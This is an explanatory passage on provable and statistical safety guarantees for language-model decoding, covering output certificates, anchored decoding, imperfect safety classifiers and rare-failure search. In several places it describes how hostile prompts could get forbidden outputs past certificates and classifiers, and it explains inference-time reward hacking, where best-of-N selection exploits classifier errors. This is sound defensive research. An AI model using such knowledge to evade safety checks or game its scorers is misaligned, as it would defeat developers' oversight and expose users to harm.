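Testing every prompt is impossible. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) notes that one prompt is enough to prove that a model leaks information, but proving that it doesn't means ruling out a number of prompts that grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Even a single prompt is hard to certify by sampling, since 1,000 harmless outputs show with 99% confidence only that the rate of harmful outputs is below 0.46%.

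Another approach relies on an assumption about the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) analyzes SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly alters characters in the prompt. The paper assumes that an adversarial suffix usually fails once at least a certain number of its characters are changed, and it estimates how often this happens from measured attacks. The guarantee may not cover a new attack that survives such changes.

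### A reference that never sees the prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, avoid assumptions about the prompt by comparing each output with a model that never sees it. Their example is a health chatbot that should not help with tax fraud, even if a user adds a string of symbols that defeats its training. They define two kinds of certificate:

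- An **atomic certificate** covers one output y. For every possible prompt, the system returns y with probability at most ε_y.
- A **domain certificate** covers a set of forbidden outputs. For every possible prompt, the system returns each of them with probability at most ε.

The forbidden set doesn't have to include everything off topic. Repeating "The sky is blue" is useless in a health chatbot, but it is harmless and nobody has much reason to provoke it.

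Their method, VALID, uses a capable main model L and a small guide model G, which they train from scratch on text from the permitted domain only. For a prompt x, it works as follows:

1. Draw a complete output y from L, and count its tokens, n.
2. Compare L(y | x), the main model's probability for y given the prompt, with G(y), the guide's probability for y without the prompt.
3. Return y if L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kn) × G(y). The developer chooses k, and a smaller k makes the test stricter.
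4. Otherwise try again, up to T times, and then abstain.

For every prompt, the probability that VALID returns y is then at most:

2^(kn) × T × G(y)

The proof has two cases. If y fails the test for a given prompt, VALID never returns it for that prompt. If y passes, the main model's probability for it is at most 2^(kn) × G(y), so each attempt produces it with at most that probability. Over T attempts, the probability is at most T times that bound. This bound doesn't depend on the prompt because the guide doesn't take the prompt as input. If it did, a hostile prompt could raise G(y) and therefore the bound.

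For example, a forbidden text of 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 under the guide, has a G(y) of 10⁻²⁰. With k = 2 and one attempt, the bound is 2²⁰ × 10⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. If an attacker finds a prompt that makes the main model certain to write this text, the text fails the test because its probability of 1 is far above 10⁻¹⁴. To get the text through, the attacker would have to find a prompt that makes the model extremely unlikely to write it, then wait for it to appear by chance.

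Emde and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The cow drinks milk". If VALID rejects it as an answer to "What does a cow drink?", it will also reject it after "Repeat after me: The cow drinks milk", a prompt that makes the sentence more likely. VALID might accept the sentence after the less direct question "Which animal drinks milk?", but only because the main model would rarely give that answer.

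This test can also reject good answers. Given a medical question, the main model may assign the right answer a probability close to one, while the guide, which doesn't receive the question, assigns it a low probability.

### What the certificates cost

The experiments covered Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The main models had 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the guides had 34 to 184 million. The forbidden texts included film reviews and an old Bible for Shakespeare, other kinds of news for computer science, and general-knowledge answers for medicine. When the researchers set k so that VALID wrongly rejected 10% of permitted texts, 95% of the forbidden texts in each domain had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

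Emde and colleagues illustrate the limit a developer might need with a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year. It would receive 10 × 86,400 × 365 = 315,360,000 requests a year, so the probability of a forbidden response must be at most 3.2 × 10⁻⁹ per request. They give the requirement as roughly 10⁻⁹, which would allow one forbidden response about every three years.

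The next table applies the same traffic to the medical system. The scores are for PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. An answer counts only if the main model answers the question correctly and VALID accepts the correct written answer.

| Limit on each forbidden output | Times a year the limit allows one such output | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 3,154 | 66.7% |
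| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.03 | 47.7% |

The limit of 10⁻⁵ lowers the score modestly, but it is about 3,000 times too loose for the service in the example. The stricter limit meets the requirement for any one output but lowers the score by more than a third. On medical questions from MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, the certified score was 14.1% at 10⁻¹⁰ and only 37.1% even at a limit of 1, which provides no guarantee.

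Allowing VALID five attempts instead of one roughly halved the number of permitted answers it wrongly rejected over much of the range of k, while the bound rose only fivefold. Using the guide alone would avoid these rejections but give much worse answers. On a toy sorting task, a small model trained only on the permitted domain produced valid sequences 60% to 67% of the time, compared with more than 91% for the general model.

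### The bound covers one output at a time

A domain certificate limits the probability of each forbidden output separately, but the developer in the example wants to limit their combined probability. If there are 1,000 forbidden outputs, each with a limit of 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, the certificate allows 1,000 forbidden responses a year instead of one. Advice on tax fraud can be worded in far more than 1,000 ways, and any of them would serve an attacker.

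Adding the bounds over all forbidden outputs would solve this in principle. Emde and colleagues note that nobody can compute the sum, because the number of outputs grows exponentially with length and the forbidden set has no precise description. They instead use the largest bound over a finite test set of forbidden texts, so the experimental certificates cover only those texts.

The sum could also be too large to be useful. For all forbidden texts of n tokens, it equals 2^(kn) × T times the total probability that the guide assigns them. With k = 2, one attempt and 100 tokens, 2^(kn) × T is about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, so the sum guarantees nothing unless the guide assigns those texts a total probability below 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

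A small bound on the probability of a single long text can mean very little, because even without a certificate, a text of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a probability of only 8 × 10⁻³¹. The researchers therefore also compare the bound with the main model's probability for the same text under an ordinary prompt. With 10% wrong rejections, the median bound for forbidden medical test texts was about 10²⁴ times lower than that probability. For off-topic answers that the main model generated itself, the median was 10³³ times lower. But for a tenth of those answers, the bound was at least 10⁸ times higher than the model's ordinary probability, so the certificate doesn't help with them.

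The guide also makes errors because it doesn't take the prompt into account. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might accept it as an answer to "How often should I shower?" The guide is too small to reliably distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and a medical guide could easily accept both "safe to take with alcohol" and "not safe to take with alcohol". Emde and colleagues conclude that VALID can probably keep a model on topic but not align it with human values.

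### Staying close to a safe model

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference model that does receive the prompt. To stop a model from reproducing copyrighted books, it combines a capable "risky" model, which may have memorized such books, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text.

At each token, the decoder picks the distribution closest to the risky model's, among those whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the safe model's is within a budget. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. If the models' predictions are similar, the decoder can use the risky model unchanged. The predictions usually differ sharply when the risky model is about to reproduce a memorized passage, and the decoder then shifts toward the safe model.

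By the main theorem, if the budgets for all the tokens add up to at most K, the divergence of the whole output's distribution from the safe model's is also at most K, for every prompt. This follows from the chain rule, by which the divergence between two distributions over texts is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. The decoder can therefore save unused budget for later tokens. It also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorized, because copying tends to begin early in the output.

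This guarantee is relative to the safe model's behavior on the same prompt. If a user pastes in a protected passage and asks for a copy, the safe model may copy it too, and the paper excludes such cases. He and colleagues also stress that the theorem is not a legal finding of non-infringement, and that it depends on the safe model's training data containing no protected text.

The trade-off was good in practice. The copying tests used passages from 16 copyrighted novels. The table compares settings that removed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model, Llama 3.1 70B, and a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that a web search supported, and fluency is a score from 1 to 5.

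| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, an earlier two-model method | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Generation was only about 1.1 times slower than with the risky model alone. A tight budget can also suppress facts that the safe model doesn't know. In a biography of the South Korean singer IU, the decoder gave her birthplace as Los Angeles at a budget of 0.5 per token and correctly as Seoul at a budget of 1. A loose budget allows copying again. Given the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the decoder recited the next lines at a budget of 15 per token but not at 10.

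The theorem allows much more copying than the tests found. A representative budget was 1.5 per token for up to 200 tokens, or K = 300. Suppose the safe model gives each token of a 200-token passage an average probability of 0.01. A standard inequality then shows only that the decoder recites the passage with probability at most 33%. Kullback–Leibler divergence is an average over outputs, so it can stay moderate even if a few outputs become far more likely than they should be.

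He and colleagues also derive a worst-case version, in which no output can be more than e^K times as likely as under the safe model. With the same budget, it limits the probability of reciting that passage to about 10⁻²⁷⁰. But e³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10¹³⁰, so for a broad category, such as dangerous instructions in any wording, the limit is below 1 only if the safe model's total probability for the category is below about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. Like VALID, this version gives a much stronger guarantee for one exact text than for all texts with the same meaning.

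### Could an SMC sampler have the same limit?

A guarantee could probably hold for every prompt, including hostile ones, but with a tradeoff that depends on how often the sampler resamples. This is an inference from the two proofs, and neither paper establishes it.

Let q(y) be the probability that one particle writes y when it follows the proposal without resampling. With N such particles, the chance that any of them writes y is at most N × q(y). Resampling can raise this chance because it can copy a particle that has written the beginning of y, and each copy may then write the rest. If the decoder resamples at R fixed points, the chance of returning y is at most N^(R+1) × q(y).

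A developer could therefore apply VALID's test to the text SMC returns, using q(y) in place of the main model's probability, and abstain if the text fails. The probability of returning y would then be at most N^(R+1) × 2^(kn) × G(y) for every prompt. With 32 particles, the extra factor N^(R+1) is 32 without resampling, about 4 × 10¹⁶ with ten rounds of resampling, and about 10³⁰² with 200. Actual runs may stay far below these limits, but a guarantee for hostile prompts can't rely on that.

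The worst-case version of Anchored Decoding could serve as the proposal instead. Any given text would then be at most N^(R+1) × e^K times as likely to be returned as it is under the safe model. The particle weights would have to treat the anchored distribution as the model, because the usual correction for the proposal would steer the particles back toward the risky model. The average-case guarantee doesn't carry over as easily, since resampling may favor the rare outputs that are furthest from the safe model.

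A limit on divergence can also conflict with the hard constraint, because the minimum divergence of −log Z from the first section applies to the safe model too. If 0.4% of the safe model's outputs pass the checker, that minimum is 5.5. A decoder limited to K = 5 would then have to leave some requests unanswered, however many particles it used. A hostile user could look for prompts with an even lower pass rate.

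## What if the safety check itself makes mistakes?

A classifier that stands in for a rule such as "no dangerous advice" will pass some unsafe outputs, and even a decoder that samples perfectly from the distribution conditioned on passing the check will return them. Checks written as ordinary programs can also make mistakes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests can miss edge cases.

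### How many unsafe outputs get through

Let u be the unsafe share of the model's outputs, m the chance that the checker passes an unsafe output (its miss rate), and s the chance that it passes a safe one. By Bayes' rule, the unsafe share of the returned outputs is:

u × m / [u × m + (1 − u) × s]

The denominator is the acceptance probability Z. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) uses the same formula to find the highest share of correct answers a system can reach with an imperfect verifier.

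In the A/B example, suppose that the 9.9% of outputs that end valid are the truly safe ones. If a classifier passes all of them and catches 99% of the unsafe ones, u × m is 0.901 × 0.01 = 0.00901 and Z is 0.108. About 8.3% of the returned outputs are therefore unsafe. The result depends heavily on how often the model misbehaves in the first place:

| Unsafe share of the model's outputs | Unsafe share of returned outputs, 1% miss rate | Same, 0.1% miss rate |
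|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 90.1% (A/B example) | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

A hostile user will look for prompts like the one in the last row. If a prompt has no safe output, everything the decoder returns is unsafe, even if the classifier misses only one unsafe output in a million.

A low acceptance probability Z can serve as a warning, because the unsafe share is at most m/Z, where m is the miss rate. SMC estimates Z as it runs, so a developer could refuse to answer when the estimate is low. With a miss rate of 1% and no false alarms, keeping the unsafe share below 0.1% would mean refusing every prompt on which fewer than about 91% of the outputs pass. The miss rate can also change with the prompt, so a threshold based on its average value may fail against an attacker.

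A stricter classifier helps if it lowers m by a larger factor than it lowers s. Suppose a tighter threshold cuts the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% but also makes half of the safe outputs fail. In the A/B example, the unsafe share falls from 8.3% to 1.8%, while the average number of attempts rises from 9 to 20. If the decoder can retry, false alarms therefore mostly add computation. However, it will never return a kind of safe answer that the classifier always rejects.

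### Why more particles don't help

Suppose that the decoder draws N complete outputs in the A/B example, runs the classifier with the 1% miss rate on each, and picks at random among those that pass:

| Outputs drawn | Requests with an unsafe answer | Requests with a safe answer | Requests with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 9.9% | 89.2% |
| 10 | 5.7% | 62.4% | 31.9% |
| 100 | 8.3% | 91.7% | almost none |

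In every row, 8.3% of the answers are unsafe. Drawing more outputs turns refusals into answers, so going from 1 output to 100 makes an unsafe answer about nine times as likely on any given request.

With few particles, SMC with a twist may return a different share of unsafe outputs, possibly a lower one, but the share approaches the same 8.3% as the number of particles grows. About 99% of the unsafe outputs that pass start with A, where safe endings are rare. Half of the A texts that pass are unsafe, compared with 0.1% of the B texts. The faulty twist from the earlier section, which scored A at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, would therefore make the answers safer by suppressing A, and adding particles would undo this. A developer who cares more about safety than fidelity might discard beginnings that rarely end safely and accept the loss of the safe answers that start the same way.

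Running the classifier several times on each output can help if its mistakes vary from run to run, but a majority vote is a poor way to combine the results. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a hypothetical case in which 40% of the answers are correct. The verifier always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the rest. Among the wrong answers, 60% have a 75% chance of passing each run, and the others have a 5% chance. With one run per answer, 56.1% of the accepted answers are correct. With a majority vote over many runs, only 50% are, because the wrong answers with a 75% chance of passing one run almost always win the vote. Requiring five passes out of five would make about 81% of the accepted answers correct, but it wouldn't stop a wrong answer that passes every run.

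### Picking the output that looks safest

Most classifiers produce a score, so a decoder could return the output with the safest score instead of picking at random among those that pass. This helps at first if the score is informative. It can backfire if the very best scores go to unsafe outputs that the classifier badly misjudges. Suppose that the passing outputs in the A/B example fall into three groups:

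| Classifier's safety score | Share of passing outputs | Unsafe share within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 50% | 14% |
| Upper half, except the top 1% | 49% | 0.7% |
| Top 1% | 1% | 100% |

The overall unsafe share is still 8.3%. If the decoder returns the highest-scoring of three passing outputs, the share falls to 5.3%. It rises to 8.4% with eight passing outputs, 28% with 32, and 64% with 100.

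Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever overestimated the item most. They present a theorem that, under best-of-N, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once. The example above fits the theorem, but the theorem appears to need an extra condition. If the highest-scoring one in a million outputs were safe again, the unsafe share would eventually fall a second time, so it would reverse twice.

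*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall in practice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of standard best-of-N rose and then fell as it drew more answers. Wachi and colleagues found a similar danger for safety in their filtering test, where ranking by one of two reward models made unsafe responses more common.

Khalaf and colleagues propose optimizing less aggressively. Their tuning procedure, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point and requires some outputs with trustworthy labels as well as scores. They also study a softer rule that selects each output with probability proportional to an exponential function of its score. A particle decoder that draws its final text in proportion to weight follows the same principle. With yes-or-no weights, it picks at random among the outputs that pass, so the unsafe share stays at 8.3% instead of climbing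 to 64%.

### A theorem about "almost surely safe" decoding

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the strongest claims in this area. In probability theory, "almost surely" means with probability one. The paper's system, InferenceGuard, uses beam search instead of particles, but the gap between its theorem and its behavior matters for any decoder that relies on a learned check.

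Each response starts with a safety budget. Every token adds a non-negative cost, and the decoder tracks how much of the budget remains. A second cost measures how unhelpful the finished response is, and this cost becomes infinite if the budget runs out. The decoder tries to minimize the expected total.

An optimal policy is a rule for choosing tokens that achieves the lowest possible expected cost. The theorem says that if such a policy exists and its expected cost is finite, it stays within the safety budget almost surely. This is because exceeding the budget has infinite cost, and any positive chance of an infinite cost would make the expected cost infinite. The expected cost can be finite only if some response stays within the budget, so the theorem doesn't apply to prompts where none does.

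Finding an optimal policy would in general require a search over an enormous number of texts, so InferenceGuard approximates it:

1. The model generates several continuations, each a block of tokens.
2. A small network called a critic reads the model's internal state. It predicts whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be.
3. If the predicted chance of staying within the budget is above one half, the continuation gets a score based on helpfulness. Otherwise it gets a large penalty.
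4. The search keeps the best continuations and repeats. For complete responses, it uses the actual remaining budget.

The system can fall short of the theorem because of its search. It also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one, but this alone would do little harm. If the penalty exceeds any possible gain in helpfulness, the best response will still be within the budget whenever such a response exists. But the beam search may never generate that response, or the critic may discard its beginning.

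In tests on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within the budget with Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% with Beaver-7B-v3, which did. Across the dataset's 3,400 test prompts, the Alpaca rate amounts to about 305 responses over the budget. The search still returned them because a finite penalty only ranks a bad response below the others. Withholding them would have raised the rate among returned responses to 100% but left about 9% of requests unanswered.

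Even then, the guarantee would cover only the learned cost model. Ji and colleagues count a response as safe if its total cost under this model is at most 10, so a harmful response counts as safe if the model scores its cost too low. A running total of non-negative costs also favors short answers. ARGS, an older method that they adapted for comparison, stayed safe mostly by giving very short answers, which scored poorly for helpfulness. Ji and colleagues leave for future work whether the theorem extends to jailbreaks.

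### Limiting the average cost

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, make the more modest claim that their method, LARA, limits the average measured harm over prompts and responses. Each response gets a single score, r − λc, where r is a learned measure of helpfulness, c is a learned measure of harm, and λ sets how much weight harm gets. LARA uses a small set of calibration prompts to find the lowest λ that meets the limit.

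This is a soft constraint. If c is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, a limit of 0.01 allows 1% of responses to be unsafe, possibly all from the same few prompts.

The theory multiplies the model's probability for each complete response by an exponential function of the response's score. Sampling from the resulting distribution one token at a time is as intractable as computing h, so Chittepu and colleagues call LARA a heuristic when it guides individual tokens. They claim an exact link to the cost limit only for methods that sample complete responses, such as best-of-N, although best-of-N picks the highest-scoring response, which is not quite the same as sampling from that distribution.

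The tests of LARA used two models with 3 billion parameters. In best-of-N sampling, setting λ below its calibrated value broke the cost limit, and setting it higher reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. But when GPT-4o-mini judged the responses on 1,024 prompts, best-of-N scored about the same for harmlessness whether λ was zero, at its calibrated value or well above it.

Chittepu and colleagues argue that the judge is at fault because it tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its two ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. This may be part of the explanation, but the same judge's harmlessness ratings improved steadily as λ rose for CD-Q, a method that guides individual tokens. Best-of-N may also have been partly exploiting errors shared by the cost models used for selection and evaluation. Human ratings of the same responses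 would help settle the question.

### How accurate are current classifiers?

The formula for the unsafe share requires separate miss and false alarm rates, but many published scores combine them. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an internal test in which a classifier applies several policies to the same text, and its answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference labels for every policy. The small gpt-oss-safeguard models did better on this test than the much larger gpt-5-thinking. However, a wrong answer may include missed violations, false alarms or both.

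GuardBench, an independent benchmark, tests classifiers on more than 33,000 English conversations in which the response may be safe or unsafe. It reports F1, which combines the share of unsafe items that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Two very different classifiers can have the same F1. The figures here are hypothetical and assume a test set that is half safe and half unsafe:

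| | Cautious classifier | Permissive classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs missed | 1% | 25.5% |
| Safe outputs passed | 66% | 99% |
| F1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Unsafe share of returned outputs in the A/B example | 12% | 70% |

Artificial Analysis, which built a benchmark for these classifiers with NVIDIA, argues that tests should measure misses and false alarms together, along with speed and cost. The miss rate matters most for a decoder that retries, because retrying can make up for many false alarms but not for a miss.

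The filtering test by Wachi and colleagues comes closer to measuring the whole system. In that test, 9.1% of single responses were unsafe despite Llama Guard. According to Meta's model card for a later version, reproduced in DeepInfra's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the goal is to reduce the overall rate of violations that users see. That goal is realistic for a classifier, but it is much weaker than a hard constraint.

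### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a decoder produces no violations on 3,400 test prompts. If its true violation rate were r, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − r)^3400. This chance is 5% when r is 0.088%, so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,135. A service with a million requests a day could still have 880 violations daily.

The number of clean trials needed grows in proportion to the level of safety:

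| Violation rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| Once a year at ten requests a second | about 940 million |

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, the prompts represent real use, and the judge recognizes every violation. If the judge catches only half of the violations, the bound for 3,400 clean trials doubles to 0.18%. The judge must also be independent of the decoder. If a developer tests a decoder with the same classifier that performs its final check, the test will find no violations, however many unsafe outputs get through, because the final check has already removed everything that classifier would flag.

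VALID's certificates avoid the need for so many trials because they bound probabilities by calculation, though only for one output at a time.

### Searching for rare failures

When violations are very rare, ordinary sampling spends almost all its computation on acceptable outputs. A learned proposal can generate violations more often. If one output in a million is a violation, a proposal that makes violations 1,000 times more likely cuts the number of outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one from about 3 million to about 3,000. Reweighting the outputs to correct for the proposal gives an unbiased estimate of the violation rate.

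That estimate is unbiased only if the proposal can produce every kind of violation. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, with no sign that anything is missing. A violation found this way still proves that a problem exists, but finding none gives less assurance than a clean record from ordinary sampling.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) use such a search during training. They point out that with billions of queries, even a one-in-a-million failure is a serious risk. Standard reinforcement learning has trouble removing such rare failures because it directly penalizes a bad output only when the model produces it, which happens less often as the model improves.

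Their method, RePULSe, trains two models together. The first is the language model that users will eventually see. The second is a proposal that learns to imitate the first model's worst outputs, by sampling from this target:

σ(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(−β r(y))

Here r is a reward model's score, and β controls how strongly the target favors low scores. This is the steering problem from the earlier sections in reverse. The proposal is trained with a modified form of contrastive twist learning, which makes it less likely to miss whole kinds of bad output. In each round, the proposal generates bad outputs, importance weights correct for its errors, and training makes the first model less likely to produce them. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside to keep the average reward high.

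In a toy test, a small model completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens, and a list of mostly swear words defined the bad outputs. The test is simple enough that the exact probability of a bad output can be calculated. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly and then stalled. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

The larger tests used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, 20,000 training prompts, and outputs of up to 20 and 100 tokens. At low rates of bad outputs, RePULSe balanced average reward and failures better than the other methods, despite making half as many updates to the main model. It also seemed more resistant to an automated search for hostile prompts, but that test covered only ten prompts.

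RePULSe makes failures rarer but does not eliminate them, so a deployed system would still need a final check. RePULSe also depends on an imperfect score. In the larger tests, Zhao and colleagues counted an output as bad if its reward fell below a threshold. They set the threshold low enough that most outputs below it were clearly bad, and they acknowledge that this misses some undesirable outputs. They also expect the proposal to have more difficulty with a well-trained model, which produces few bad outputs to learn from.

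The same kind of search could test a particle decoder. The proposal would be used to find outputs that pass the decoder's checker but that an independent judge considers unsafe. Each such output would expose a specific error in the checker, which a developer could correct and test again. The proposal would need careful protection, since Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable model trained to produce bad outputs could cause serious harm if leaked or stolen.
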